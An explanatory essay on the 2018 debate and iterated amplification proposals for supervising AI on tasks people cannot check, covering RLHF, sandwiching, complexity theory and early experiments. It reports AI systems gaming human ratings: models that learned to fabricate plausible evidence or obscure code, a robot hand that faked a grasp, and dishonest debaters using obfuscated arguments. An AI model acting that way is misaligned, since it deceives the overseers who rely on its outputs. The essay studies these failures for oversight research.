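# Debate and iterated amplification: why two 2018 alignment proposals took years to test

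## Supervising work that people cannot check

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed two methods, debate and iterated amplification, for training AI systems on work that people cannot check. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, and training rewards each for winning. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw in an answer once an opponent points it out, even if the judge would never have found it alone. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by delegating parts of it to copies of the system in training, and the system then learns to imitate the answers they produce together. Each round starts with better copies than the last, so the questions can get harder.

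Both methods were proposed with little evidence. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) tested debate on images of handwritten digits, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles. Both experiments used a program in place of a person. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) listed both ideas among the promising proposals but still found "relatively little empirical work to date". Most tests in ordinary language came between 2020 and 2026.

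### Learning from demonstrations and ratings

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. Sometimes a program can compute this signal, as in Go, where the rules determine who won. Most useful tasks have no such program, as Christiano and colleagues observe, so people supply the signal. A person can demonstrate the task, for example by labelling an image or steering a robot by remote control, and the system learns to copy. Or a person can judge what the system did. Judging works for more tasks than demonstrating, because people can often recognise a good result that they could not produce. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a person may be unable to control a robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip, but can see whether the backflip succeeded.

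The usual way of training on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), contractors watched pairs of video clips of a virtual robot and picked the clip "in which better things happen". For one robot, "better" meant further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the three steps used with language models. People rate a collection of outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

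An AI system can also do the rating, which turns RLHF into RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model compare pairs of responses against about ten written principles. They trained the reward model on these comparisons for harmlessness, but still used human ratings for helpfulness.

All of this assumes that the rater can tell good work from bad. Suppose a town councillor with no engineering background has to judge a two-hundred-page report on whether an old dam is safe. She cannot write such a report, so she cannot demonstrate the task for an AI system. She can say which of two reports she prefers, but her choice will depend on how clear and confident each one sounds and how well it fits what she already believed about the dam. An AI system trained on her ratings will get better at those things. She will not mark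 a report down for an error in the soil calculations on page 140, but she may mark it down for an honest paragraph about uncertainty. Adding more councillors would not help much, since they would all miss the same error.

A person who cannot check a dam's design could wait to see whether the dam holds. Christiano and colleagues consider this option for a public transit system, but they estimate that each new piece of evidence would take ten years to arrive, which is far too slow for training. They call such tasks "beyond human scale" and include economic policy and the security of a large computer network among them. In practice, developers use a quicker measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system that optimises hard for that measure may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings.

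A small example of this problem already existed when they wrote. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case of a robot hand that was meant to learn from human ratings how to grasp objects. The raters saw the scene from one camera, and the system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easy to judge. They could do this because they could see what had gone wrong, but nobody can add an equivalent cue to the dam report without already knowing where the error is.

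Wen and colleagues measured the effect in language models. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, depending on the set-up. People also accepted more of the outputs on items that the model got wrong both before and after training. When the reward model for the passage task was trained on human ratings of that same task, people accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it. For programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The question-answering model had become better at fabricating plausible evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tend to try.

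When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed ratings, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. The time limits weaken the analogy with the councillor. A patient reader with the whole passage could have caught many of the errors, whereas she could read the dam report for a month and still be unable to judge it. Because the experiment tested raters who lacked time, we can only infer that raters who lack expertise would probably do no better.

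Using an AI rater does not remove the difficulty. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as the reverse, so the model consistently picks up any flaw in the rater's principles. Bai and colleagues say that an AI rater must keep up with the ability of the model it rates and remain aligned with what people want, so someone still has to establish that it does both.

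### Experiments without a superhuman system

Scalable oversight is the general name for methods that let a weaker supervisor give reliable training feedback to a more capable AI system. Bowman and colleagues mostly have human supervisors in mind, while *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) defines the term as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. In debate, too, the judge (whoever decides which side won) may be a person or a weaker model. A model judge costs little to run and can read thousands of debates, but its verdicts are poor evidence of how people would judge them.

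Such methods are hard to test. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues pointed out that no existing system broadly exceeded human abilities, so researchers had no suitable system to supervise. More capable models would remove that obstacle, but experimenters still could not score the supervisor if nobody could tell whether an answer was right. Researchers have therefore created an artificial gap in ability, using questions whose answers the experimenter knows but the supervisor does not.

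Sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021, is one way to study this problem experimentally. The experimenter picks a task on which a model has more relevant knowledge than ordinary people but less than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting the experts or anything they have written. The experts only mark the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues give the example of people with no clinical training trying to get only sound medical advice from a language model trained on a great deal of real research as well as outdated and debunked material. If non-experts can reach expert standards this way, there is some reason to think that experts could use the same method to supervise a system more capable than they are.

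Good experiments of that kind are hard to set up, and many researchers have settled for information asymmetry, in which the debaters see a text that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 using debaters that know more than the judge, since there were few systems that think better than the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes the common version, which uses short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters have read the story and may show the judge verified quotations from it.

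Hiding a text from a supervisor is an imperfect substitute for a gap in skill, because a method could handle the first very well and the second badly. A quotation immediately settles many disputes about a story. If the councillor's only problem were that someone had locked the dam report in a drawer, two engineers reading passages aloud to her might solve it. But she does not understand soil mechanics, and no passage in the report will fix that.

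The usual baseline for debate in these experiments is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and no opponent replies. The adviser usually argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who guesses scores 50%, the same as in a two-answer debate. Michael treats consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, because the judge sees one persuasive case and has to decide whether to believe it. It is a rather harsh stand-in, since an ordinary assistant does not set out to defend a wrong answer half the time, and this may explain some of debate's advantage over consultancy.

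### What a test can show

When someone reports that debate or amplification "works", the claim could rest on any of four quite different findings.

A finding about debate may be theoretical. Researchers can use mathematics, without any participants, to settle whether honesty wins when both debaters argue as well as anyone could before an idealised judge. Irving and colleagues gave an encouraging answer for debaters with unlimited computing power. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, considered it still unclear whether debate works for debaters with realistic limits.

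Both proposals depend on abilities that people may not have. Debate needs judges who follow an argument to its end even when they dislike the conclusion, and Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might keep believing whatever they already believed. Amplification needs people who can break a hard question into useful parts and combine the answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their own puzzles "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

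The question may be whether models can find the weak step in an opponent's case, or answer a subquestion reliably enough for someone to build on the answer.

The question may instead be whether training a system by rewarding it for winning makes it more honest. Good judges and capable debaters do not guarantee this. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, after which one starts lying again and wins for a while. Buhl and colleagues add that a model might avoid trying certain winning arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them. For that reason, they treat the questions separately. Their argument holds only if training has come close to the best available play, that play is honest, and human input usually rewards correct answers.

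Published assessments often fail to distinguish the four. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for debate primarily theoretical, with little validation at scale. That seems fair for training but too harsh for judging, since Michael could already report experiments with human judges in 2024. His narrower complaint was that the studies had shown supervisors reaching more accurate verdicts, whereas the field wants models that become more accurate because of the supervision.

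Theory, human experiments and model training also have different prerequisites, so a delay in each means something different. A proof needs neither volunteers nor a language model, so if the theory came late, either the problem was hard or few people worked on it. Tests of people needed participants and perhaps a website. Irving and colleagues planned debates in which humans played every role, and thought it possible to study biased moral judgment "without waiting for general dialog agents". Weak models are therefore a poor excuse for starting human experiments late, though a good one for delaying debates between models, since the same paper described unrestricted dialogue systems as far from human performance. Training experiments needed the most, including capable debaters, a judge whose decisions were worth training on, and enough judgments and computing power to run the training. OpenAI's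 *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that people were left out at first because they would have complicated a prototype. OpenAI intended to bring them in later.

### Three explanations for the delay

One possible explanation is that few people worked on these methods, or that those who did had too little money and time. *Safetywashing* (2024), a critique of AI safety benchmarks, offers some support for this. It reports that scalable oversight had gained traction among researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic with ties to effective altruism, but had drawn limited engagement from the wider AI research community. Michael expected that debate would need investment on the scale of existing RLHF pipelines to compete with them. If a lack of people or resources was the obstacle, even tests that needed little money or time should have gone undone, including those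 that needed no AI. The amount of published work should also have risen and fallen with the number of people assigned to it, regardless of what the models of the day could do.

Another explanation is that the researchers of 2018 had reasonable plans but no models capable of carrying them out. If so, tests should have followed quickly once models were good enough, and earlier attempts should have failed because the models argued badly or lost track of the argument. This explanation needs a threshold fixed in advance, because otherwise someone could blame the models for any delay by raising the threshold. "Good enough to debate" could mean able to read a 5,000-word story and argue about it, or better than human experts at their own subject. Models reached the first level years before anyone could seriously claim they had reached the second.

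The remaining possible explanation is that the proposals had unresolved conceptual problems. If so, researchers would have run tests, and the tests would have stalled on the same difficulty even when different groups ran them with better models. The most likely such problem is the obfuscated argument, a long, wrong argument whose error neither debater can locate, so the honest debater cannot refute it. Stronger models might not help, because the dishonest debater gets stronger too. In 2025, seven years after the original proposal, Buhl and colleagues' case for debate still had to assume, among other things, that obfuscated arguments could be overcome.

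The three predictions are harder to tell apart in the historical record than in theory. A researcher who suspects a conceptual flaw has less reason to spend a year on experiments, and from outside that looks like scarce effort. Unpublished failed pilots look the same. The explanation may also vary by experiment and over time, because human debates, model debates and training runs had different prerequisites, and the obstacle to each could change as models improved. A lack of capable models could explain why nobody ran a particular experiment in 2018 without explaining why nobody had run it by 2023.

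## The two proposals of 2018 and the experiments in their papers

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, two years before the company released the language model GPT-2, according to Quanta Magazine. When he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published their debate proposal in May 2018, they thought language models were still too weak to argue with each other. They therefore described debate as a game in which a move could be a sentence or a single pixel of an image. The amplification paper followed in October.

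### The debate game

In its simplest form, as Irving and colleagues set it out, the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge looks at the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

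The judge also needs an instruction for choosing the winner, such as picking whoever "said the most useful true thing". Debate is a training method, so after training a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer without holding the rest of the debate. A debater that has learned to win should open with an answer that would survive an attack.

Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regard the claim as empirical, so it may be true in some settings and false in others. Where it is true, they hope both debaters will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, and that ordinary training methods will find something close to that strategy. They also hope debaters will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures, since otherwise few developers would want to use debate.

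The main example in "AI safety via debate" is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that his passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply left that could change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end it, since he might have felt sure about Bali because he had forgotten about his passport, and then sure about Alaska because he had never heard of the expedited service.

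The debaters do not cover everything that matters to the choice, such as beaches, summer temperatures or the merits of Hawaii. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule makes more sense at the end of training, when each debater should already be opening with the best answer it can find, than it would for friends planning a trip, who ought to learn from each other as they talk.

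A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. All the possible arguments about the holiday form a tree, in which every statement branches into all the possible replies. The full reason for choosing one destination is the whole tree, which is too large to show anyone. But the players choose which path the debate takes through the tree. If Alice had a better reply at some point, she would have used it, so her defeat on this path is evidence that she would have lost on the others too. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can conclude that the winner is probably the better player, even if she can't evaluate their moves. The inference depends on the skill of both players, and if Bob is much stronger than Alice, his win is poor evidence that his answer was right.

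The same approach could help with documents too long for the judge to read. Suppose two systems each write a report for the town councillor on whether her dam is safe. One can show her the soil calculation on page 140 of the other's report and argue that it is wrong. She cannot judge a soil calculation, so the two systems have to keep narrowing the dispute until they reach something she can check, perhaps whether a number in the report matches the laboratory's record. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving describes a similar case, in which one debater hides a malicious argument in the middle of a 300-page book. The opponent can win just by pointing to that passage, so the first debater's best strategy is to write a good book from the start.

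Debate also differs from a school debating contest, where the organisers assign the sides and a team loses points for leaving an argument unanswered. In debate, nobody has to defend a falsehood, and a debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points. The debaters need this second rule to reduce the tree of arguments to a single path. Irving and colleagues suspected that human judges would find the rule unnatural. A judge who hears one moving argument and one misleading argument may still believe the moving one after the other has been refuted. A debater may also answer that the question is too hard to settle, but it has to defend that answer like any other, because debate would be useless if "nobody knows" always won.

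### A theorem about ideal players

Computer scientists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a very large sudoku has a solution is in NP, because a completed grid is quick to check, however long it took to find. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time. PSPACE contains P and NP, and most researchers believe it contains much more, though nobody has proved it.

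Irving and colleagues model the human judge as H, a program that runs in polynomial time. On its own, H can solve only problems in P, a case they compare to learning from demonstrations. If one system can offer H a piece of supporting evidence, the question becomes whether there is any evidence that H would accept. This covers NP, and they compare it to learning from human ratings. With an opponent, the question becomes whether there is evidence that H would still accept after every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply" to the question, and a polynomial number of rounds covers all of PSPACE.

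The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves the problem. The proof takes two sentences because a textbook result already shows that every PSPACE question can be written as a polynomially long chain of moves and replies with a quick check at the end. The new idea in 2018 was to treat the program that does the final check as a supervisor and the two players as AI systems in training.

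No real debate meets the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes a judge who has limited time but never makes a mistake, and debaters who have unlimited computing power and always find the best move. It also lets us choose the judge to suit the problem, whereas a developer can only use the people available. Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only", and the theorems that relax some of the assumptions came years later. The result still matters for the proposal, because if an honest debater could lose to a dishonest one when both played perfectly before a perfect judge, there would be little reason to try debate with people.

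### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how a weak judge can settle a question it could not answer alone. A computer can quickly test whether one number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers with up to n binary digits, so testing them all takes exponentially long. In the debate, Alice states how many primes are in the whole range and in each half, and the judge checks that the halves add up to her total. If they do but the total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

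Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16. There are really six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 0 and 0 | 15 |

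The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts have to add up at every step, so she could only have moved the error. If she had said six and told the truth throughout, Bob would have ended at a number she was right about, whichever halves he disputed. Four splits are enough for 16 numbers, and 64 would be enough for 2⁶⁴ numbers (about 18 billion billion).

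The judge had to do only a few additions and one primality test. Bob's job was much harder, because he had to know the true count in every half. If he knew only that the total was wrong, he would have to guess which half to dispute, and could easily end at a number about which Alice was right. Debaters who use obfuscated arguments exploit this weakness.

A similar method works for a long simulation, such as one of a physical system. Alice states what the system looks like at the midpoint and at the end, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. The method fails when the simulation involves chance, because Alice can choose random events that each look plausible but together lead to an outcome that would almost never happen. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. It also matters for forecasts of what a policy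 or a new drug will do, since these usually involve chance.

### Debates about handwritten digits

The debate paper's experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, while the debaters saw all of it. Before the debates, Irving and colleagues trained two judges to recognise digits from randomly chosen non-black pixels. The judge that saw six pixels was right 59.4% of the time, and the one that saw four was right 48.2% of the time. They then kept the judges fixed, because training them alongside the debaters would have required the correct answers, which would not be available in the situations that debate is for.

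In each game, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing a pixel, three each in the six-pixel game, and the judge then decided which digit fitted the pixels better. Neither player could lie about a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading pixels. In the post that accompanied the paper, Irving and colleagues describe a liar trying to pass off a 5 as a 6 by revealing pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest player replies with pixels from the top right corner, where a 6 usually has none.

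Neither player had learned to debate. Each chose its moves by tree search, a method from game-playing programs, trying out 10,000 possible continuations before every move. The search could check each continuation against the actual judge, so the players came close to the best possible play against it. The experiment therefore tested whether the honest player wins when both sides play very well, but could not test whether training would produce players that good.

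| Pixels revealed | Accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, lie can change | Honest player wins, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest player did much better when the liar had to name a false digit at the start. Without that rule, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit, so it could start by hinting at an 8 and switch to a 9. With the rule, each pixel that did not fit the declared digit counted against the liar. Alice's fixed count of seven primes restricted her in the same way. Moving second also helped the honest player, especially when the lie could change. In four-pixel games without the rule, the honest player won 68.4% of the time when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first.

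The 59.4% and 88.9% figures are not quite comparable. With random pixels, the true digit had to beat all nine others on a single set of pixels. In the debates with a fixed lie, the honest player faced each of the nine possible lies in a separate game and could choose different pixels each time, but losing any game counted as a loss overall. The lies that succeeded were mostly 8s and 9s. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was partly because players could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player could not rule out an 8 by showing a black patch where an 8 would have ink.

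More seriously, the experiment compared debate with random pixels but not with consultancy, so it could not show whether having an opponent mattered. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later rerun, adds this comparison, using images divided into 36 cells of which the judge sees four. It uses open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. With a fixed judge like the one from 2018 and players that always found their best move, debate produced the right answer more often than consultancy on all six versions of the image sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points. But debate was never more than 2.9 points better than averaging the judge's verdicts over every possible choice of four cells, which requires no debaters. Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when the researchers trained judges on the evidence that each method produced. Among judges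 that could see which digit the players were defending, the best debate judge reached 94.1% on handwritten digits and the consultancy judge 94.4%.

The opponent in these games seems to have helped mainly by keeping the other player away from rare combinations of cells that fool an untrained judge. That could be useful with people, who have blind spots too. The benefit in the theorem is different, since there an opponent makes it possible to settle questions that a single adviser could not. Images may also be a poor test of that benefit, because a few random cells already reveal a lot about a picture, while a few random lines from a book will rarely answer a question about it.

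### Cats, dogs and human judges

Irving and colleagues also built a website on which three people could play a version of the game in ordinary language. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles to show where things are, and each may reveal one pixel, which cannot be faked. Suppose Alice says truthfully that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details until one conflicts with a pixel that Alice can reveal.

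Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it "extremely difficult to lie", though they published no count of games or wins. They wrote in their post that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a consistent false picture takes effort. This makes the result harder to extend to AI systems, because part of the honest player's advantage came from how slowly people make things up, and a language model might invent consistent details of a dog as quickly as it could describe the real cat.

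Disputes about pixels are also unusually easy to settle. Irving and colleagues imagine a harder case, a debate about a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice claims to have found the first mistake, and the debaters narrow the dispute to one small inference from statements they both accept. The judge may be able to see that the conclusion follows without knowing what many of the words mean. Alice cannot retreat to an earlier line, because she said this was the first mistake. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find the example unsettling. They did not know whether people are good at checking logic in terms they don't understand, or whether a debater could get a flawed step past both the judge and the opponent. They also doubted whether every good argument could be narrowed down this way, since many conclusions rest on many weak clues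 that a person has to weigh together.

In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving raised a further worry. People could not judge every training debate, so a model would have to imitate the human judge in most of them. If judging turned out to require human-level ability, developers would have to build and align a human-level judge before they could use it to train debaters. Irving hoped that checking whether one statement is consistent with the next would require less than human-level ability, but he said the question was unresolved.

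### How iterated amplification works

Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert, X for the model in training, and Amplify^H(X) for the expert working with several copies of the model. Given a question, the expert asks X a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then gives a final answer. X then learns to produce that final answer without the subquestions.

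They illustrate this with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. The expert might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The expert can then split the cost question into construction and maintenance, and estimate construction costs by looking up what similar projects cost. To combine the answers, the expert has to decide, for instance, how much disruption during construction a faster service is worth. X learns these values from how the expert combines the answers, without anyone writing them down as a separate goal.

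A person could not answer the millions of questions that training requires, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate the expert. Four processes then run at the same time:

1. The expert answers some questions with the help of X, and the system records each subquestion, each reply from X and the final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records, learning to predict which subquestions the expert asks and how the expert combines the replies.
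3. H′ takes the expert's place and answers many more questions with the help of X. Christiano and colleagues write this combination as Amplify^H′(X).
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

H′ should need far fewer examples than X, because it learns only how to split questions and combine replies, not how to solve whole problems. But it must keep training, because the expert reacts to replies from X, which change as X improves.

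At first, X answers at random and can't help the expert. The expert can still answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. The expert can then use X for easy subquestions and so answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer as well. The expert and X together always have to stay a little ahead of X alone. OpenAI compares the process to the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that repeatedly learned from the results of its own search. But amplification has no score like the one the rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero, so it relies on how the expert splits questions and combines the answers.

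If this works, X will approximate the answers that an exponentially large team of experts would give. The subquestions are only used to generate training examples, so X may reach those answers by a very different method than the experts would. This keeps X fast, but if X answers without generating subquestions, users have none to inspect.

### One decomposition, and five puzzles

One puzzle in the paper concerns permutations. A permutation σ rearranges a fixed set of items, such as people in numbered seats, so that whoever is in seat x moves to seat σ(x). The puzzle is to find σᵏ(x), the seat where that person ends up after the same rearrangement is repeated k times. The expert can look up a single move but has to ask X about longer sequences. If k is even, the expert asks X where half the moves lead, then asks where the same number of moves leads from there. If k is odd, the expert does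 this for the first k − 1 moves and looks up the last one.

For the 13th power, this gives σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))). Suppose five people sit around a table and everyone moves one seat to the right each time, with the person in seat 5 going to seat 1. To find where the person in seat 1 ends up after 13 moves, the expert asks X where six moves lead from seat 1 and gets seat 2. The expert then asks where six moves lead from seat 2 and gets seat 3. Finally, the expert looks up the last move, which leads to seat 4. This is correct, since 13 moves are two full circuits plus three seats.

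X can help only if it can already answer questions about six moves. It learned to answer those from examples in which the expert used σ⁶(x) = σ³(σ³(x)), and it learned to answer questions about three moves from examples in which the expert looked up each move. Training therefore starts with two or three moves, then goes on to four to seven, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63. Mistakes can build up along the way. If X is wrong about six moves from either seat, the answer for 13 will probably be wrong too, and X may learn it. In the experiments, the combined system was slightly less accurate at each new level than X was at the level below.

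Christiano and colleagues tested the method on this puzzle and four others, and counted how often the training process queried the hand-written program that stood in for the expert.

| Puzzle | Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k moves? | Halve the number of moves | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that depends on earlier ones? | Find the values of the variables in its definition | 6,000 |
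| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern? | Put 0 and then 1 in the first blank, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first step, then ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

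The experiments compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, which trained the model on correct answers to the full questions. Amplification solved all five puzzles. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computing per question, because it had to produce its own training answers. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification used none and made at most 24,000 calls to the program. The aim was to match supervised learning with less information, so a small loss of speed did not count as a failure.

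This was a good test of whether the training process is stable. X was learning from answers it had helped to produce, and those answers changed as it improved, so early mistakes could have spread until training failed. That did not happen, but the program always split the questions correctly, and the researchers had chosen the mix of training questions so that every subquestion would come up reasonably often. They also started with small puzzles and moved to larger ones as X improved, which supervised learning needed too.

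Christiano and colleagues gave reasons to expect that people could split up real questions too. Organisations often achieve more than any of their members could alone, and copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees because they have no competing career interests or office politics. The splitting also does not need to be efficient, since X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. This argument is persuasive for a single round, but over many rounds the expert must keep finding ways to improve on an increasingly capable X, and the puzzles could not show whether a person would run out of useful questions.

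### How the methods are related

Although the debate paper came out first, Irving and colleagues found debate while trying to understand amplification better. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Irving recalls thinking about a system that gives an answer, a second part that explains the answer, a third that explains the explanation, and so on with no clear end. AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from the same line of work, gave him the idea of having each part look for flaws in the one before. That would turn the whole system into a zero-sum game, and machine learning had just proved to be very good at those.

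Debate and amplification are linked mathematically by two equivalent definitions of PSPACE, a class of problems. One defines it as the problems that a game of polynomial length between two opponents can settle. The other defines it as the problems solvable by recursion, which means splitting a problem into parts and splitting those parts again, for a polynomial number of levels. Debate corresponds to the game and amplification to the recursion, so in theory they should be able to handle the same questions.

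Amplification and debate can both be used to count the primes in a range. With amplification, the expert asks copies of the model for the number of primes in each half of the range and adds the replies. The copies learned to answer for each half from similar questions about quarters. Every part of the range contributes to the total. With debate, Alice states the total, and the players examine only the parts that Bob disputes.

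This makes debate less dependent on the person's ability to think of the right question. Irving's example in the interview is a group of people assessing a job applicant. None of them wants to be racist, but the applicant's name is influencing them, and nobody thinks to ask whether it is. In amplification, that subquestion would be missing, and the model would learn the biased answer. In debate, a debater could point out the bias, because doing so might win. Debate can also be shorter. If the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, Bob only has to name a better one than Alice did. An amplified system would have to find the best destination through rounds of comparisons, about ten rounds for a thousand destinations.

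Christiano and colleagues point out that amplification also has an advantage over debate, because an independent copy of X answers each subquestion, whereas a debater has a case to defend. Someone who asks a copy of X what similar bridges cost should get its best estimate, while a debater has a reason to choose the bridges that most help its case. Irving and colleagues suggest using ideas from each method in the other, either by training the part of an amplified system that asks subquestions to look for inconsistencies, as a debater would, or by having debaters learn from statements that people have written.

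### The tests that the papers asked for

Irving and colleagues presented debate in natural language only as a proposal, and listed the work they thought should come next. They wanted theory that allowed for judges who make mistakes and debaters with limited computing power. They also wanted experiments with people on moral questions, to test whether a biased judge becomes less biased as a debate grows from one step to two or three. In other human debates, experts could argue before a judge with less time, information or training. For machine learning, they asked for more games like the one with digits, in which a program imitates some weakness of human judges. Finally, researchers would need to learn how to combine debate with other safety methods, because debate does not address problems such as inputs that differ from anything in training.

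Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped to test debate in natural language "as soon as possible", if necessary in a narrow setting that a weak model could handle. For debates in which people stood in for the models, they recommended assigning one debater to lie, since both might otherwise choose to be honest.

Christiano and colleagues listed similar next steps for amplification. They wanted future experiments to replace the program with a person and use tasks for which no program can supply the answers. They expected many important applications to involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and then training X to maximise it, which they had not tried. Researchers would also have to work out which questions to train on, since X has to learn to answer every kind of subquestion that might come up. Language models were an obstacle for amplification too, because imitating a person's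 choice of subquestions might require a very good model. A test in which other people answered the subquestions, however, needed no model. OpenAI wrote in October 2018 that it was already working on more realistic problems for both methods.

When the Future of Life Institute published its interview with Irving in March 2019, every debate experiment with models still used images. Irving said the team was trying to move to language and saw two ways to do it. People could play all the roles, or models could hold very short debates with a question, an answer and a single objection, which might only point to the word or phrase in the answer that looked wrong.

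## Human debates at OpenAI and the obfuscated arguments problem, 2018 to 2020

Irving saw two ways to move from images to language. Having people play every role was the one that could start without better models. He and Amanda Askell, also at OpenAI, argued for it in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019).

### The case for replacing models with people

Their proposal borrows from research on human-computer interaction, where a hidden person sometimes plays the part of a machine that nobody has built yet. Here two people would play the AI debaters, and everyone involved would know it. The experiment would involve no machine learning, so a psychologist could run it. It would test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given kind of question and a given judge.

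Irving and Askell thought there might be a sharp threshold in judges' ability, with debate helping above it and doing harm below it. Debaters do well by pointing out a judge's prejudice if he will then drop it, but if he enjoys hearing it confirmed, they do well by confirming it, and training makes the prejudice worse. Irving and Askell called this an intuition and did not know on which side of the threshold most people fall.

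Human debates could measure how well untrained people judge, whether training improves them, and whether someone who judges physics debates well also judges legal ones well. Philip Tetlock's forecasting research had found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, year after year, which encouraged Irving and Askell to think that researchers might find or train equally good debate judges. Experiments could also compare two sets of debate rules. Irving and Askell expected results about which rules work better to carry over to future AI systems more reliably than any accuracy figure.

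Some tests would not need a known right answer. In an earlier study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés and found that otherwise identical applicants got different response rates depending on whether their names sounded white or African American. A debate version could check whether the name still sways a judge after a debater has objected to it, without anyone having to know which applicant deserves the job.

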